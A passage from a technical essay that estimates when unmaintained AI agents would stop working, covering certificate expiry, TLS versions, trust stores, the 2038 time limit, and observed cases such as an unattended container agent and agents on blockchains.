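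OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, uses the same two authorities. In April 2026 both issued 90-day certificates for names under api.openai.com. One OpenAI API server had a Let's Encrypt certificate valid from 15 November 2025 to 13 February 2026 and a Google Trust Services certificate valid from 8 December to 8 March, so for about two months it could have presented either.

The logs record which certificates an authority issued, but not which one a server sent or which chain came with it. One of the two certificates may have been a backup. Cloudflare's *Certificate authorities* lists Let's Encrypt, Google Trust Services, SSL.com and Sectigo as authorities that can supply backup certificates for sites Cloudflare serves. A site could therefore switch authority without its owner doing anything, and a frozen client might trust one authority but not the other.

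Google's services, including its Gemini models, may use certificates from any authority on a list that Google updates regularly. Google also requires clients to handle both RSA and elliptic-curve certificates. Microsoft planned to move the certificates it manages for Azure customers to two DigiCert roots, Global Root G2 and G3, before Mozilla and Chrome dropped the older DigiCert root in April 2026.

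The certificate logs don't record TLS versions. AWS's *TLS 1.2 to become the minimum TLS protocol level* covers all of Amazon's cloud services, including those that customers can use to call language models. AWS expects nearly all client software built after 2014 with Amazon's tools or another modern development environment to meet that minimum. Running `openssl s_client` with `-tls1_2` tests whether a server at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company still accepts TLS 1.2.

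OpenAI has a beta feature that lets an organisation require a client certificate as well as the usual access key. Programs then call a separate address, which rejects any request without a valid certificate. An abandoned agent set up this way has no substitute for its client certificate, so the certificate's expiry date goes into the formula and could be the earliest on the list.

### A hosted-model agent frozen in December 2026

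Our example agent runs on a rented 64-bit Linux server with automatic updates turned off. Its trust store dates from December 2026, and its program uses OpenSSL 3.5. The server gets the time and looks up addresses through machines the hosting company maintains. We assume for now that somebody keeps paying and the model remains available.

| What the loop needs | When it could fail |
|---|---|
| Address lookup | No date, because the hosting company's staff update the resolver |
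| Correct clock | No date before 2038, and none then if all the software uses 64-bit time |
| Path to a root through Let's Encrypt | 2030 to June 2035 |
| Path to a root through Google Trust Services | 2028 to June 2036 |
| Shared TLS version | Hardly before the late 2030s |
| Shared signature algorithm | Perhaps after 2035, if servers follow the US proposal |

The early end of the range for Google Trust Services assumes it moves its servers to a new root in 2028 without a cross-signature the agent can use. The late end is when GTS Root R1 expires.

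The two certificate paths are substitutes of an unusual kind, because the server makes the choice. If the model company sends a certificate the agent can't verify, the agent can't ask for the other one. A company that switches between the two authorities would therefore cause interruptions after the first path fails, and the agent would stop for good once both had failed:

- **first interruption:** min(2030, 2028) to min(June 2035, June 2036), or 2028 to June 2035
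- **final stop:** max(2030, 2028) to max(June 2035, June 2036), or 2030 to June 2036

The agent seems most likely to stop in 2031 or 2032. Mozilla's fifteen-year limit pushes Google's servers off GTS Root R1 by June 2031, and the cross-signature that links Let's Encrypt's new root to its old one expires in September 2032. If the company used only one of the two authorities, only that authority's range would apply.

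The agent could still stop earlier than this range if a serious flaw is found in TLS, or later if a new cross-signature is issued.

If nobody keeps paying and the account has enough credit for eight months, the agent stops in August 2027, years before any of the certificate dates. The company may also withdraw the model by then. The certificate estimate is therefore an upper limit on how long most hosted-model agents run.

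### The same program on a 2014 system

The age of the operating system affects whether a date stops the program only if the program relies on that system for certificates and TLS. Two current coding agents get their certificates from different places.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes with its own copy of Mozilla's root certificates, so a version from December 2026 would still have the 2026 roots on a 2014 system. Anthropic says Claude Code also trusts the operating system's roots, except in installations that run on Node.js versions older than 22.15.

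Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, uses the operating system's root certificates by default, according to *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* (2026). If the system's trust store dated from 2014, Codex would have only the roots of that year. Two settings, CODEX_CA_CERTIFICATE and SSL_CERT_FILE, can point it to a different file. A company's setup tools often set SSL_CERT_FILE, so a program can keep reading an old file even while updates keep the system's trust store current.

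A program built in 2026 might not start on a 2014 system, because it may need newer system libraries. Assume it does start, and that it uses the root certificates and TLS library of a system last updated at the end of 2014.

That system can use TLS 1.2 but not TLS 1.3. Like a system whose trust store was frozen in 2015, it can't verify Let's Encrypt certificates, and it can verify those from Google Trust Services only through the GlobalSign cross-signature that expires on 28 January 2028.

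If a site doesn't choose between the chains with and without that cross-signature, Google Trust Services chooses the one it considers best for ordinary use. The agent might therefore reach its model one month and fail the next, after the company changes its certificate. If the company uses only these two authorities, the agent will stop working permanently by 28 January 2028, and it may have stopped already.

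Two other routes could last longer. Cloudflare also offers certificates from SSL.com, whose intermediates are cross-signed by an authority dating from 2004. Mozilla added DigiCert Global Root G2 in July 2014, so a trust store from the end of that year may contain it. If so, the agent would have a substitute if it could also call a model through an Azure server that used that root. DigiCert plans to issue from newer roots by default from November 2026, so this substitute might work only briefly.

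### A self-hosted agent

If the language model runs on the same 64-bit machine as the agent program, the program calls it without TLS, and the agent uses a local tool such as a command line, most of the dates on the list no longer apply. The agent still needs power, working hardware, its own files and enough disk space, but no certificate or standard gives a date when any of these will fail.

The 2038 limit is the only remaining fixed date that could stop the agent's loop itself, through a program or database that still uses 32-bit times. If a test with the clock set forward finds no such fault, there is no known date when this agent would stop outright, and it will run until something breaks or somebody turns it off.

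Small changes to the setup can make the agent vulnerable to an early date again. If the operator protected the local model with a two-year certificate, the agent could stop when that certificate expires. An agent with only remote tools again depends on web certificates. Even if it can choose among a hundred interchangeable websites, they may all depend on a few certificate authorities.

Losing one tool often has little effect on the rest of an agent. On 11 September 2025, Twilio, which provides phone and video services to programs, stopped accepting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 on one address, according to its *TLS v1.0 and 1.1 Support Deprecation* (2025). That address hosts documentation and files for its voice, video and messaging products. A self-hosted agent limited to the old versions would have lost access to those files but could still have called its model.

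### Verdicts for each hard clock

The table shows what would happen if nobody repaired anything. The 2014 column is for the program that uses the old system's root certificates and TLS library. "Already stopped" means an earlier date has probably stopped the program.

| Hard clock | Hosted model, frozen December 2026 | Same program on a 2014 system | Self-hosted, frozen December 2026 | When the failure appears |
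|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate chains no longer lead to a trusted root | Outright stop, 2030 to June 2036 | Outright stop, by 28 January 2028 | Loss of web tools | Next full handshake |
| Servers drop TLS 1.2 | No effect | Outright stop, if still running | No effect | Next full handshake |
| Servers drop TLS 1.3 | Outright stop, hardly before the late 2030s | Already stopped | Loss of web tools | Next full handshake |
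| Servers require post-quantum key exchange | No effect with OpenSSL 3.5 | Outright stop, if still running | No effect with OpenSSL 3.5 | Next full handshake |
| A client certificate required by the model company expires | Outright stop | Outright stop | No effect on the model | Next full handshake |
| The agent's own server certificate expires | Loss of incoming requests | Loss of incoming requests | Loss of incoming requests | Next time somebody calls it |
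| DNS root key changes | No effect with a maintained resolver | No effect with a maintained resolver | No effect with a maintained resolver | As stored answers run out |
| Secure Boot certificates expire | No effect | No effect | No effect | At restart, if at all |
| Package-repository key expires | No effect on installed tools | No effect on installed tools | No effect on installed tools | Next attempt to install or update |
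| GPS week rollover, November 2038 | No effect with maintained time servers | Already stopped | No effect with maintained time servers | Next time correction |
| Network time rollover, February 2036 | No effect with the usual program, ntpd | Already stopped | No effect with the usual program, ntpd | Next time correction |
| Unix time limit, January 2038 | No effect if all times are 64-bit | Already stopped | No effect if all times are 64-bit | At once, or earlier for future dates |

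A failure at the next full handshake will usually show up quickly, because an agent calls its model many times a day. An open connection or a saved key can delay the failure, and a restart can make it happen sooner.

An agent that can administer its own machine could replace an old trust store, so the certificate dates matter only for agents that can't. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent's changes to itself can break things that used to work, so an attempted repair might stop the agent before the date it was meant to avoid.

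### Trying an old system today

One way to check the estimate for 2014 is to start a system image from that year in a virtual machine and let it call current servers. Unlike the 2038 test, this one needs a network connection and today's date. The image should contain no real passwords or access keys, because its software has many known security holes. For each server, run:

`openssl s_client -connect HOST:443 -servername HOST -CAfile STORE`

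STORE is the trust store file that the agent's program would use. The last lines of the output give a verification result, and "0 (ok)" means the client found a trusted path.

Old versions of `s_client` send the site's name to the server only if the user adds the `-servername` option. Clients send this name at the start of the handshake, using an extension called Server Name Indication (SNI), because one machine often hosts many sites. Without it, the test could fail on a server that the agent's own program can reach.

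The oldest clients can have the right root and still fail because they can't tell the server which site they want. Cloudflare's *Browser compatibility* says that the company's standard certificates work only with clients that support SNI, which sends the site's name, and that devices not updated since 2011 may lack it. On Cloudflare's free plan, a client must also support elliptic-curve certificates.

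Most published reports of old systems connecting to model companies' servers come from people asking for help. In about 2023, a user of CentOS 7, a Linux system first released in 2014, described a failed connection to api.openai.com in the forum thread *SSL*. The error was "unable to get local issuer certificate", which means the program couldn't find a trusted issuer for the server's certificate. That check comes after the client and server agree on a TLS version, so they had already agreed on one.

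The system's age may not have caused this failure, although it is what one would expect from an old trust store. The user was running Python 3.9, which came out in 2020, and had also told the program to read a different certificate file. Many others in the thread had certificate errors on newer machines and traced them to company networks that decrypt and inspect traffic. Several fixed the problem by adding the network's root certificate to Python's trust store.

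Another forum post, *The request was aborted*, describes a program that could call OpenAI from Windows 10 but not from Windows Server 2012 or 2016. The program had TLS 1.2 switched on, so a missing protocol version doesn't easily explain the failure. OpenAI's server and the older systems may not have had a set of algorithms in common, but nobody in the thread established the cause.

These reports are too few to show what usually fails first. They do suggest testing outside a company network, and testing each step separately because a program may report only that it couldn't make a secure connection.

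A single successful test isn't enough either, because the model company could present a Google Trust Services certificate that day and a Let's Encrypt certificate a month later. Repeating the test over several months, or checking which authorities appear in the certificate logs, makes a wrong conclusion less likely.

The estimate for the 2026 trust store can be checked against the 2014 store, which lasted almost seven years for Let's Encrypt certificates and will last about thirteen at most for those from Google Trust Services. The 2026 store is estimated to last for less time, roughly three to nine and a half years, mainly because it depends on roots that were already ten or eleven years old when it was frozen, and Mozilla now stops trusting a root for websites after fifteen years.

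### What stopped agents that people left alone

*The Container That Forgot to Stop* describes a 37-day experiment in early 2026 in which an AI agent ran in a container on an office laptop. The agent called its model, Kimi K2.5, over the internet, and a scheduler woke it at regular intervals, every ten minutes by the end. For the last 23 days, the owner gave it no instructions but still looked at the summaries it posted to a chat channel.

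The agent wrote documents, built tools and posted on a forum for AI agents until the model subscription expired around 5 March. From then on, the model company's server returned an error for every call. One error was that the server couldn't verify the membership, and another was that the account had reached its usage limit.

The container kept running. When the owner checked on 7 March, it had 25 processes and was using 978 mebibytes of memory. The scheduler was still waking the agent every ten minutes, which comes to nearly 300 failed calls in two days. The agent's last status file still read "PROGRESS CONTINUOUS", because updating it required a model call.

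The error messages also show which dependencies were still working. The agent could receive these messages only because its machine had found the server's address, verified its certificate and completed the TLS handshake. In terms of the formula, the subscription had the earliest date and no substitute. The owner could have looked up that date in advance, as with a certificate's expiry date.

The owner could also have undone the stop by renewing the subscription and restarting the container, with all the agent's files still in place. The stop was outright only because nobody did so. The last step in the agent's plan for when it got stuck was to ask a human for help, which can't count as a substitute once the operator has gone.

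An agent's behaviour can make its money run out sooner. At one point this agent woke every minute or two instead of every ten, and posted much the same replies 25 times in a row. A loop like that could use up weeks of credit in days on an account that charges for each call.

Money also ran out first in a larger experiment, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which ran six agents for about twelve weeks and told them to stay alive on a budget. They began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day, a rate at which $600 would last 40 days.

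The first income any of the agents earned by itself was $5, a third of one day's allowance, from a stranger who bought a book of its essays on day 85. Early in the experiment, one agent spent most of its daily budget waking up every five minutes during the night and going back to sleep.

One of the six ran on a local model, so a cancelled model subscription wouldn't have stopped it. But it talked to the others through Discord, an online chat service, which it would have lost if its machine could no longer connect. Masumori and colleagues also created accounts and repaired failures for the agents throughout, so the experiment is poor evidence about how long an agent's software lasts without maintenance, though it is good evidence about money.

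None of these agents ran long enough to reach a certificate or protocol date. These cases are consistent with the estimate that a hosted-model agent usually loses its account first, but they don't show whether the dates in the 2030s would stop an agent.

### Agents on blockchains

Some agents hold their money and identity on a blockchain, a shared record copied across thousands of independent computers. Hu and Fangting (2026) argue in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that such an agent doesn't die when its owner does. They say it can "only go bankrupt", meaning it freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction, and that anybody could revive it decades later by sending it money.

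The paper is a work of speculative design built around a fictional technical standard from 2035, so it doesn't measure how long agents last. But it draws on a real system, Spore.fun, whose agents have held their own wallets since 2024 and paid their own running costs. A study of that system recorded that some agents survived and others died out.

The claim is strongest for the records on the blockchain. As long as enough computers keep the chain running, the agent's balance and contracts remain, and a payment can reach its wallet. Hu and Fangting write that when an owner dies, "No key expires, no contract lapses". That is true of wallet keys, which normally have no expiry date.

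An agent that uses a blockchain still needs a computer to run its program, which has to reach a language model outside the blockchain and send transactions to the network. If the program calls the model over HTTPS, it is subject to the same certificate and TLS dates as any other agent that uses a hosted model, however much money the agent has.

Suppose an agent is frozen in December 2026 and somebody revives it in 2056. GTS Root R1, both of Let's Encrypt's older roots and GlobalSign's Root R46 will have expired, the last of them in 2046. The payment would arrive, but until somebody updated the program, it probably couldn't connect to a model over the web.

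The agent could avoid web certificates by buying its model calls through a blockchain network that uses its own protocol. That removes the certificate dates from the formula but adds other dependencies. The network's computers receive updates, so the frozen program must still work with the newer versions. Somebody must also keep selling a model the program can use. Hu and Fangting expect that companies could refuse to serve an ownerless agent or freeze its digital money.

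Secure hardware can add a written expiry date. Many of these agents run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. Nobody can look inside to see which program is running, so the processor signs a statement identifying it, called an attestation. Anyone who relies on the attestation has to check the chain of certificates that links the signing key to the processor's manufacturer.

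Hu and Fangting discuss this hardware but give no expiry dates for its certificates. The dates have to come from the certificates on the particular machine, and they matter only if whoever checks the attestation enforces them.

An expired attestation certificate wouldn't necessarily stop an agent that is already running. The failure would appear the next time the agent had to prove what it is, for example after a restart or a move to another machine. If it needs a fresh attestation to recover its secret keys, it could lose access to the money in its wallet, and sending it more wouldn't revive it.
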